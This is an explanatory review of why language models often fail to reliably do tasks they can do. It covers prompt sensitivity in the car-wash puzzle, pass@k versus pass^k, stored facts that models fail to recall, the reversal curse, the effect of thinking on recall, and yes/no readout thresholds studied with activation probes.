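# Capability and reliable deployment of AI models, and whether scaling closes the gap

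## Capability, reliability and the kinds of scaling

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its capability is what it can do under stated favourable conditions, such as the best available prompt, several attempts or a little extra training. Its reliability is how dependably it does the same task under the conditions in which people use it. Models are often capable of tasks that they do not perform reliably. Whether scaling closes this gap depends on the kind of scaling, since the word covers larger models, more training and more computation per answer.

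A question about a car wash shows the gap. In February 2026 a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test in which only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials.

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put the car wash question to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the distance raised to 100 metres. With no further instructions, the model recommended driving in 0 of 20 runs. Telling it to act as an expert adviser changed nothing. When the prompt also made it write out the situation, task, action and result in that order, it recommended driving in 17 of 20 runs. In all 17, it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in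 the three failures its task statement was about the person. Supplying facts helped less. When the prompt mentioned that the car was parked in the driveway, the model recommended driving in 6 of 20 runs. Jo also followed up wrong answers with "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", and the model corrected itself 95% of the time when the original prompt had no further instructions. Jo concedes that this is a leading question, and the study is a small pilot on one model and one puzzle. But the same parameters produced both the right and the wrong answers, so missing knowledge is a poor explanation for the failure.

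The repair was also fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the test on the newer Sonnet 4.6. The reasoning instruction alone gave 100 correct answers out of 100. The same instruction gave 0 of 20 and 6 of 20 when placed inside two longer prompts of the kind real products use. A developer who tested the instruction by itself would have seen a perfect score and shipped a product that mostly fails. This is a failure in use, in which the model fails at a task even though it demonstrably has the knowledge or skill the task needs.

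### Models, sampling and agents

Developers train a model in two phases. In pretraining, they feed it a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to each token that comes next in the text. Facts and skills end up spread across these parameters rather than stored in a separate database. In post-training, they train the model further on worked examples, on human preferences between answers, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a scoring rule rewards the good ones.

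To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the surrounding software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The software can pick the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. More often it samples at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Jo set the temperature at 0.7, so the same prompt could yield 17 successes and 3 failures. Many current models also produce intermediate text, called thinking, before the final answer.

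An agent is a model that takes actions, such as searching, running code and editing files, and uses the results to continue. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, define it as a model plus a harness, the code that builds the prompts, calls the tools, keeps track of state and runs the loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any score for an agent measures the model and harness together. Changing the harness can therefore change the score even when the model stays the same.

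### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky addressed this problem in linguistics in 1965, when he separated competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the difference with a native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows how to conjugate "swim" but slipped, whereas someone who speaks only English and cannot follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

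Firestone, a psychologist, wants researchers to take the same care with machines, and borrows the method from work on infants. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating without support, as if surprised. Measuring how long they look doesn't depend on their motor skills, so it can reveal knowledge that their ordinary behaviour hides. The method can also confirm that an ability is missing. Psychologists taught a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language to get around the limits of its vocal tract, and Nim learned some words but never the grammar. Firestone's machine equivalent is a set of image-recognition networks that stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, even though no awkward answer format or similar handicap could explain the failure.

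Without such negative results, the distinction could be used to excuse any failure. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard "under ideal conditions", so someone defending a model can always say that conditions were not ideal. Evaluators can prevent this by naming the favourable condition in advance and running the test under it.

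Millière and Rathkopf are mainly concerned with two opposite errors. One is to infer an ability from a success, as when a teacher credits a student who cheated. The other is to deny an ability after a failure, as when a teacher writes off a student who knew the material and panicked. Researchers guard well against the first error in language models, they argue, and badly against the second. They describe three ways in which a model can fail despite competence:

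- The test may demand something extra. Asking a model which of two sentences is better English often gives worse results than checking which of the two it assigns the higher probability.
- The model may have too little computation available, like a student who has to do a long sum without paper.
- Another process inside the model may interfere. Small networks trained on modular arithmetic can contain a working general method while memorised answers still spoil their output.

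Models' well-known trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" is a similar case. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deflating Deflationism* that the model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens and can't see the letters directly. They conclude that an isolated failure rarely rules out a capacity. There is stronger reason to doubt the capacity when a model's success disappears across many small changes to a task, as there is when a student's marks collapse whenever another teacher sets the test.

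The car wash example shows the first error equally well. Li and colleagues point out that "drive" is the right answer both for a model that takes into account where the car has to be and for one that tends to favour driving for any errand. If the errand is instead to buy a gift card at the car wash, the two models give different answers. Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which a small edit removes the hidden constraint, and ran ten models on both versions. Claude Opus 4.6 respected the constraint practically every time it applied, the best result of the ten. But it also acted on the constraint in 18% of trials where there was none, compared with 10% for human raters, and it dropped to fourth when the two versions were scored as a pair. All ten models scored higher when the versions were scored separately than when they were scored as pairs.

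Researchers still debate how far the distinction suits language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests locating competence in the probabilities a model assigns to strings of text, and performance in what it answers when prompted. This is workable for grammar, but it is much less obvious which string would represent the ability to fix a software bug.

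### Three meanings of "can"

People who say that a model can do something "in principle" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own test.

When people say a model can do a task, they may mean that some prompt or some attempt succeeds. Sonnet 4.5 can solve the car wash problem in this sense. This claim is the easiest to check, but it is weak if many attempts are allowed, because a lucky guess counts.

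They may mean that light fine-tuning, a small amount of further training, brings the ability out. The reasoning is that if an update is too small to contain a skill, the model must already have had it. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7.6 billion parameters, and used reinforcement learning to train just 13 new numbers that adjust its existing weights. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, which is hardly enough to hold the arithmetic skills the problems require. Training on worked solutions with an update of the same size reached only 83%, so one failed attempt at fine-tuning does not show that an ability is absent.

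Some of the 15-point gain may come from how the untrained model was tested. Elsewhere in the same paper, Morris and colleagues list the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure they take from earlier work, and training 13 parameters adds less than four points to that baseline. The average across six mathematics benchmarks still rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training every parameter. Morris and colleagues also note that similar problems may have appeared in the Qwen models' pretraining data.

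Or they may mean that the information is present in the model's internal state. Researchers test for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from the model's activations. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters some 1,700 factual questions and drew 1,000 answers to each question. Their probe scored each answer from the model's activations. They paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher.

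On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong candidates even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", did not appear in 1,000 samples, yet the probe ranked both Volvo answers above all the other candidates.

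So a model can hold an answer internally and still fail to give it in repeated attempts. The same experiment also showed the reverse, since on many questions the model gave a right answer at least once but the probe scored a wrong one higher. At least one of the 1,000 attempts was right for 44% of the questions, while the answer the probe scored highest was right for only 24%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest the model may have guessed the right answers that the probe missed.

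Presence inside the model is the least useful of the three to someone who needs an answer, and the easiest to overstate. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of detecting what the model has learned, and that a model may not use information that a probe can find. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) found the second problem in two models that take images as well as text. On the three visual attributes tested, the models were limited more by how they used visual evidence than by how they encoded it.

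### At least once, or every time

Two measures put numbers on the gap between capability and reliability. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Take a model that succeeds 90% of the time and give it four independent attempts. Pass@4 is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%. Pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%. Both figures describe the same model on the same task. To bring pass^4 up to 99%, the model would have to succeed on about 99.75% of single attempts. (Real attempts are not independent, since whatever trips the model once tends to trip it again.)

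Anthropic recommends pass@k where one success is enough and pass^k where customers expect the right behaviour every time. Relying on pass@k also requires a way to recognise the successful attempt. A programmer can run a test suite, but someone asking a factual question usually has no equivalent check.

The gap between the two measures widens when tools are unreliable. *Claw-Eval* (2026) made agents' tool calls fail or stall at random, at rates of up to 60%. Pass@3 hardly changed, while pass^3 fell sharply. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, the most robust of the three models tested, the gap grew from 9.9 to 20.5 percentage points. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports the same gap without deliberately induced failures, and finds that reliability has improved more slowly than capability.

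### Kinds of scaling

Most people use "scaling" to mean increasing training scale, which is the number of parameters and the amount of pretraining data. Training scale determines much of what a model stores, but increasing it does not reliably fix a failure like the car wash. Li and colleagues measured how strongly seven open models, from 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, favoured "walk". Six favoured it on every phrasing, and the strength of the preference did not fall steadily with size. The largest model answered "drive", but it only weakly preferred walking to a coffee shop ten metres away, so its correct answer was due in large part to a general lean towards driving. Size may help in another way. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed smaller updates to come close to their best performance.

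Scaling post-training means using more computation after pretraining to train a model with examples, preferences or reinforcement learning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that 1,000 worked examples were enough to produce strong reasoning, and argues that pretraining therefore sets the ceiling on a model's capability. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) partly agrees, presenting evidence that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas training on another model's reasoning adds new ones.

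Scaling at the time of use spends more computation on each answer without changing the model's parameters. A standard model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it must emit a token, and writing out its thinking gives it more steps. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that instead repeats its internal processing as many times as the user allows. In one example, the model had to fill in the blank in a passage about someone who was making lamps out of glow sticks and mason jars and had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few repetitions the model preferred "jars", and after more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks", with no training in between.

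Sampling more attempts also uses more compute at the time of use, but its effects are different. It raises pass@k almost by definition, but it doesn't improve the success rate of a single attempt. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, some answers never appeared in 1,000 attempts.

### Where an ability gets lost

An ability can only get lost if pretraining or later training stored it, so the first thing to establish is encoding: whether the fact or skill is in the parameters at all. After that it can drop out at any of these stages:

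1. Recall, when a new question needs a stored fact and the model does not retrieve it.
2. Readout, when the internal state favours the right answer and the model gives another.
3. Elicitation, when the prompt, the answer format or the available tools fail to bring the ability out.
4. Repetition, when the model succeeds on one run and fails on the next, or after a trivial rewording.
5. Length, when it manages each step and loses the thread over a long task or conversation.
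6. Human use, when people ask for the wrong thing, leave out what the model needs, or cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

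## Facts a model has stored but does not recall

A model that gets a factual question wrong may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact but failed to recall it. An accuracy score counts both as the same error, although only the first calls for more or better pretraining. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test that distinguishes the two. They conclude that the strongest models have stored nearly every fact in the test, and that most of these models' remaining errors are failures of recall.

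### Separating storage from recall

The WikiProfile test covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their pretraining data. Each fact connects two entities, and the order in which the article mentions them matters. For example, one fact connects the Scottish band Love and Money to the bassist Bobby Paterson, who formed it with three former members of Friends Again. The article mentions the band before Paterson.

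Two tasks check whether a model has encoded this fact. In the first, the model continues the opening of the article, which is cut off just before Paterson's name. In the second, it receives the same passage followed by a question asking who the bassist was. Both recreate the context in which the model probably saw the fact during training. The question is included because post-trained models are trained to answer questions and may continue an unfinished sentence in some other plausible way.

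Four questions then test whether the model can recall the fact without the passage. Two direct questions name the band and ask for the bassist, one in the article's wording and one in everyday language. Two reversed questions name Paterson and ask for the band.

The model answers each question eight times, and a second model grades the answers. The score for a question is

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers),

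which leaves out answers too vague to grade. A fact counts as encoded if g is above 0.5 on either of the two encoding tasks. It counts as known only if g is above 0.5 on all four questions.

Suppose a model completes the passage correctly 3 times out of 8 and answers the question that follows the passage correctly 6 times out of 8. The second result is enough for the fact to count as encoded. Suppose the model then gets 7 and 6 out of 8 on the direct questions, and 5 and 4 on the reversed ones. The last score is exactly half, which does not clear the threshold, so the model doesn't "know" the fact, despite giving 22 right answers out of 32.

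Calderon's team repeated the four questions with thinking switched on, and sorted each fact into one of five profiles:

- Encoding failure: the fact is neither encoded nor known.
- Recall failure: the fact is encoded, but the model does not know it even with thinking.
- Direct recall: the fact is encoded, and the model knows it without thinking.
- Recall with thinking: the fact is encoded, and the model knows it only with thinking.
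- Inference without encoding: the fact fails both encoding tasks, but the model gets it right with thinking. It may have worked the answer out from other facts or guessed it, or the encoding tasks may have missed it.

If thinking lifts the last reversed question above the threshold and the other three stay above it, the Paterson fact is reclassified from "recall failure" to "recall with thinking". The encoding tasks always run without thinking, to make it harder for a model to reason its way to a fact it has not stored.

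### Larger models store more and recall more of it

Thirteen models gave more than four million answers. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26–34% of all facts directly and still failed on 11–12% with thinking. Recall failures made up 87% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and 72% of those of GPT-5.2, which encoded slightly fewer facts.

Google's open Gemma 3 models come in several sizes and provide the test's best evidence on training scale. Between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of facts. Recall failures rose from 13% to a peak of 33% at 12 billion parameters and were 32% at 27 billion. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that scaling increases what a model stores without necessarily improving what it can access.

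But a model that has encoded only 14% of the facts cannot fail to recall more than 14% of them. The number of recall failures was almost bound to rise as the models stored more. A fairer measure is the share of encoded facts that a model fails to recall, which follows from the figures in the paper's appendix:

| Model | Facts encoded | Recall failures, share of all facts | Recall failures, share of encoded facts | Encoded facts not recalled without thinking |
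|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 13.0% | 91% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 28.9% | 67% | 76% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 32.8% | 51% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 31.6% | 41% | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.8% | 19.0% | 23% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 19.6% | 21% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 12.2% | 13% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 10.9% | 11% | 26% |

On this measure, recall improved at every step up in size. The smallest Gemma directly recalled about 6% of what it had stored, and the largest recalled 47%. Scale therefore improved recall as well as storage, though storage grew faster for most of the range. The pessimistic reading is still partly right, because even the largest Gemma directly recalled less than half of what it had stored.

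Some of the improvement may not be real. A small model's "encoded" facts probably include a larger share of lucky guesses from the passage, and those guesses won't pass the four questions. But the few facts a small model does store are probably the best known ones, which should be the easiest to recall, and that would make the improvement look smaller than it is.

The frontier models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro fail to recall 11–13% of the facts they have encoded, compared with 41% for the largest Gemma. This gap can't all be attributed to size, because OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of these models, and their training data and post-training differ too. The last column suggests that thinking accounts for much of the gap. Without thinking, GPT-5-mini was only slightly better than Gemma 3 27B, and GPT-5 was slightly worse than the older GPT-4.1. With thinking, GPT-5 did much better than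 either. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to think before answering, whereas GPT-4.1 and Gemma were only instructed to reason step by step.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) took questions that 16 open models had answered wrongly and supplied the first token of the correct answer. They counted only answers of two or more tokens, so the model always had to produce the rest itself. The hint corrected 40–50% of the errors in every model but the three weakest, and the models with 70 and 72 billion parameters were also in this range. Larger models made fewer errors, but the hint fixed about the same share of them. Larger models therefore had fewer recall failures, which agrees with the table.

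### How much of the gap comes from the test

WikiProfile counts a fact as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six, the passage would be giving it no help. It would still appear to encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and to know 0.9⁴ = 66% of them. The rules alone would produce this gap of 33 percentage points, which is about the size of GPT-5's.

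Real questions about the same fact are not independent, so this exaggerates the problem. GPT-5's results by direction allow a better estimate. Without thinking, it passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, both reversed questions for 74%, and all four for only about 65%. If "known" means answering in the direction in which the article states the fact, the shortfall drops from about 35% to about 17%, which is still substantial.

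The choice of threshold matters less. Calderon's team repeated the analysis with several other thresholds, up to 0.99, and still found nearly all facts encoded in the frontier models and many recall failures. The lopsided rules also can't create the differences between rare and popular facts, or between thinking and not thinking, because the same rules apply to both sides of each comparison. They can exaggerate those differences, because requiring four passes compounds any weakness.

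Guessing is harder to rule out, because the passage before the missing name has a median length of 100 words and may reveal a good deal about the answer. Calderon and colleagues told the model that selected the facts to reject obvious completions, such as the country of an airline based in Johannesburg. Three further checks removed almost two thirds of the candidates. But these filters still rely on one model's judgement of what another could guess. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma's low score shows that a very weak model can't guess much from the passages, but it is little evidence of how much GPT-5 could guess. A good control would use passages about events after a model's training data ends, because the model could complete those correctly only by guessing or inference.

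Sok's team had the same difficulty with their hint. Someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it. The team therefore paired questions that called for the same type of answer, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. In the four models tested, either token usually changed the answer. The models continued the correct token more confidently on 60–67% of questions, compared with 50% by chance, but they could still have been guessing fairly often. Testing without a hint gives better evidence that a model has stored the answer. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned through each question 16 times, at least one attempt was right on 77% of the questions that the hint had corrected, compared with 59% of all the questions it had got wrong.

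A deeper objection is that a model may not have a single stored copy of a fact to recall. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), an interpretability study, disabled the parts of a model that encoded a fact for one task and measured the effect on its answers. It reports evidence that models store the same fact separately for different task formats. If so, a model could have stored what it needs to complete the article about Love and Money but not what it needs to answer a question about the band. WikiProfile's measurements would still stand, but some apparent recall failures would occur because the model had not stored the fact for the format being tested.

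### Rare facts

Failure to memorise explains only a small part of why the frontier models on WikiProfile do badly on obscure facts, although it has long been researchers' usual explanation. Calderon's team compared facts from the least viewed and most viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of more than 21 points.

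Storage is still a problem for small models. The gap in encoding was much larger in Gemma 3 4B than in the frontier models, so more storage would help a model of that size. "Rare" here means rare for Wikipedia, so the 95–98% figure gives no reason to expect a model to have stored a fact from a local newspaper or a company's internal handbook, which may never have entered the pretraining data.

### The reversal curse

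*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the researchers fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as one naming Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". When asked reversed questions, such as who directed "A Journey Through Time", the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

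More pretraining data doesn't solve the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) attribute this to Zipf's law, by which a few things come up constantly in text and most come up very rarely. Even the whole internet may therefore state a rare fact in only one direction. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and this did far better on reversed tasks than standard training with the same amount of computation.

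The training objective also affects recall. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on one reversed task, while Llama, which was trained only to predict the next token, scored 0%. An altered fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

The reversal curse is much milder for real facts, probably because pretraining text often states them in both directions. All the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash still did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. GPT-5, for example, answered 83% of direct questions correctly and 74% of reversed ones. When the models could choose from four options, nine of the 13 did better on reversed questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the association in both directions and only fail to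 produce the answer.

This conclusion is stronger than a multiple-choice result can support. The options for the reversed question about Paterson were Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The question mentions Friends Again, so that option is easy to rule out. A model that had stored the fact only in the direction from band to Paterson could still start from the option "Love and Money" and check whether it leads to him. The result is therefore good evidence that the model has stored the fact, but weak evidence that it has stored it in both directions.

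### Restating a fact helps more than repeating it

A model can memorise a text perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about it, as Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed in *Physics of Language Models*. They generated six-sentence biographies of 100,000 fictional people, giving each person's date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on these biographies alone, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

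A model trained for about 540 passes over a set of biographies, one per person, could reproduce the details almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on dates of birth, at 33%, because the date always came straight after the name. A larger model trained for 1,350 passes also failed, and no fine-tuning setting made either model succeed.

Allen-Zhu and Li then wrote five biographies for each person, with different wording and the sentences in a different order. They kept the model and the amount of training the same, so each version appeared about a fifth as often. Accuracy rose to 96.6%. Different wording alone brought it to 41%, and five shuffled versions of the original sentences brought it to 70%.

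The results differed because of what the model had connected each fact to. In the single biographies, the employer always followed the date of birth, birthplace, university and subject, so the model learned to predict the employer from all of those together. A probe of the model's activations could not identify the employer until just before it appeared in the text. A question contains only the person's name, which was not enough for the model to recall the employer. With varied biographies, the probe could identify the employer as soon as the person's name appeared.

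Varied biographies of some people also improved the model's recall of facts about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography apiece, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the varied examples had to resemble the facts in question. Mixing questions and answers into the first round of training also raised accuracy, to 86.6% with a single biography per person.

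The experiment used tiny models in an artificial world, and real pretraining text is far more varied. But it showed that two kinds of "more data" had different effects. More passes over the same text improved storage, while new versions of the text made the facts usable. This may explain why rare facts are hard to recall. A famous band appears in interviews, reviews and fan arguments, but an obscure one may have only a Wikipedia article and copies of it. A model would then see a fact about the obscure band often enough to store it, but in too few versions to recall it. Page views are only a rough measure of this variety, since they don't count how many versions of a fact were in the training data.

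### Why thinking helps

A model that has stored a fact as part of a sequence might be able to reach it by going through the sequence, even when it can't recall the fact directly. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the tenth king of Nepal. It gave a wrong name without thinking, but with thinking it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers then switched thinking off and gave the model the facts from its earlier thinking, except the one that named the tenth king. It still answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless filler of similar length instead, it named the seventh king.

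A wider test covered three models that can run with or without thinking, using two sets of 1,000 factual questions. Thinking raised pass@k in every case, and with many attempts it nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on one of the sets. Most of the questions ask for a single fact. Thinking helped no more on the minority that required several steps or some reasoning, so most of the benefit must come from something other than working through steps or reasoning about the question.

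Part of the benefit of thinking comes from the extra computation, whatever the text contains. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on single attempts rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single "Let me think." helped less, which suggests that the length made the difference. But performance on the first set declined once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

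The other part comes from recalling related facts, which the researchers call factual priming. Across many questions, lists of facts from the model's own thinking helped more than filler of the same length, even without any statements that gave away the answer. For a single attempt, though, most of the gain seems to come from the filler. In another experiment in the same paper, normal thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9%, only slightly above the filler's results. The facts appear to matter more for what the model can answer given many attempts than for what it answers on the first.

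Recalling related facts is also risky, because the model may get them wrong. The researchers used a model with web search to check every fact in Gemini's thinking. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of final answers were right when all the intermediate facts were right, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions cause errors in both the intermediate facts and the final answers, which explains some of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts with correct facts raised accuracy to 31.3% on the first set and 59.8% on the second. This method has limited practical use in its current form, since anyone who can search the web to check the intermediate facts could also look up the answer.

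WikiProfile supports the view that thinking mostly retrieves what a model has already stored. When models trained to think could not recall a fact directly, thinking recovered it 40–65% of the time if it was encoded and no more than 20% of the time if it was not. Thinking also helped most where direct recall was weakest. It reduced the gap between rare and popular facts from about 21 points to 12.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, and the gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2 for GPT-5.

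Thinking made recall more reliable in models trained to think, which got more of their eight answers right. The Gemma models from 4 to 27 billion parameters, which were only instructed to reason step by step, became more capable but less reliable. They were more likely to give at least one right answer, but less likely to be right nearly every time.

Even models trained to think may not use thinking well to recall facts, perhaps because developers mostly reward it on mathematics and code. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that four such models recalled facts better when the prompt explicitly told them to think step by step. Reinforcement learning on factual questions can improve their recall further. It can also make thinking less necessary. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding a model's own rare correct answers taught it to recall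 those answers reliably and directly, without adding new knowledge. The method works only if the model occasionally finds the correct answer.

Further training can also damage recall. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) fine-tuned a model for a specialist field and found that its score on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended general knowledge questions, fell from 65% to 44%. Its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed the same or rose slightly. Those tests cover different facts, so the comparison does not prove that the model still stored the answers it no longer gave. But a developer who checked only the multiple-choice scores would have missed the drop.

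## Answers present inside the model but missing from its output

A model can recall a fact or work out an answer and still lose it at readout, the last step, when its internal state is turned into text. Researchers study this loss by comparing what a probe can read from the internal state, how the model scores the possible answers, and which answer it gives. In the best-controlled case so far, a single misplaced threshold caused most of the loss. Some reports of larger losses compare measures that aren't comparable, or rely on probes that may have picked up something other than the answer.

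### A model that always answers yes

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave 1,200 small logic problems to Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each problem listed some premises and a candidate conclusion, and the model had to say whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the rest differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not" or two swapped names. The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so it scored 50%. Reversing the order of the two answer options made no difference.

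The researchers then trained a probe on the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token in a prompt. They recorded the activations at one layer for each problem and labelled them valid or invalid. To this data they fitted a logistic regression, which weights each number so that the weighted sum is high for valid conclusions and low for invalid ones. They did not change the model itself. The problems followed 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 topics, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure left out of its training.

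The probe reached an AUC of 0.96. AUC, also written AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen foil, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC depends only on the ranking, it is the same whatever cutoff separates yes from no.

### From internal state to answer

From its final internal state, the model computes a score for every possible next token. For a yes-or-no question, what matters is the margin between two of them:

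m = score of YES − score of NO.

If the software allows only those two answers, the model answers YES when the margin m is above zero and NO when it is below. The margin is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final state, with the same weights for every problem, so it can leave out information that the state contains. The answer then depends only on the margin's sign, so the margin's size is lost too. A model that writes freely can also fail by giving neither answer.

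Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5.0 and 3.6, and two foils have margins of 4.0 and 2.8. The valid conclusion has the higher margin in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. But all four margins are above zero, so the model answers YES every time and is right half the time. Raising the threshold from 0 to 3.2 changes the answer for the second foil to NO and increases accuracy to 75%, without any change in what the model computes.

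Qwen3-0.6B failed in this way. Without any probe, its margins ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.89, but every margin was positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 of the structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly, so the new threshold recovered about 31 of the 40 points between the model's answers and the probe's, and only the other nine required access to the model's internals.

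When a model's answers carry no information, comparing the two AUCs gives one of three diagnoses:

- Wrong threshold: the answer scores rank well, but the cut-off is in the wrong place. Anyone who can see the scores can repair this.
- Misaligned readout: a probe ranks well but the answer scores don't. The information is in the internal state, and the weighted sum that produces the scores misses it. A repair needs access to the internals.
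- Nothing there: neither ranks well, so there is nothing for a better readout to recover. (A simple probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.)

The researchers tested whether their method could return the third diagnosis by writing problems about an ant moving around a grid and asking whether it ended at a given position. Each false position was the true end of some other path, so the position alone didn't reveal the answer. The model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.54 for the answer scores and 0.58 for the probe, so there was almost nothing to find. On paths of two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.59 and 0.70, respectively, which suggests a partial computation that the readout mostly missed.

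One failure fits none of the three. When the prompt asked for arbitrary letters, "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" otherwise, the larger Qwen3-4B had an AUC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options, meaning it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly but in reverse. The model could tell the conclusions apart but swapped the letters, and no choice of threshold can correct that.

### What moves the threshold

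The offset depends heavily on the prompt. Villuri's team tested 90 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and option order, using five models from three families. Accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93, while the quality of the ranking changed far less. Once the average was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was no better than chance, regardless of how good the ranking was.

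This also limits the repair, because a threshold fitted for one phrasing gave only 63–75% accuracy on another whose offset differed by two standard deviations. A developer would therefore have to refit the threshold whenever the prompt changed. Refitting is easy when the share of valid conclusions is known. Placing the threshold at the median margin, on the assumption that half the conclusions were valid, also gave 81% accuracy.

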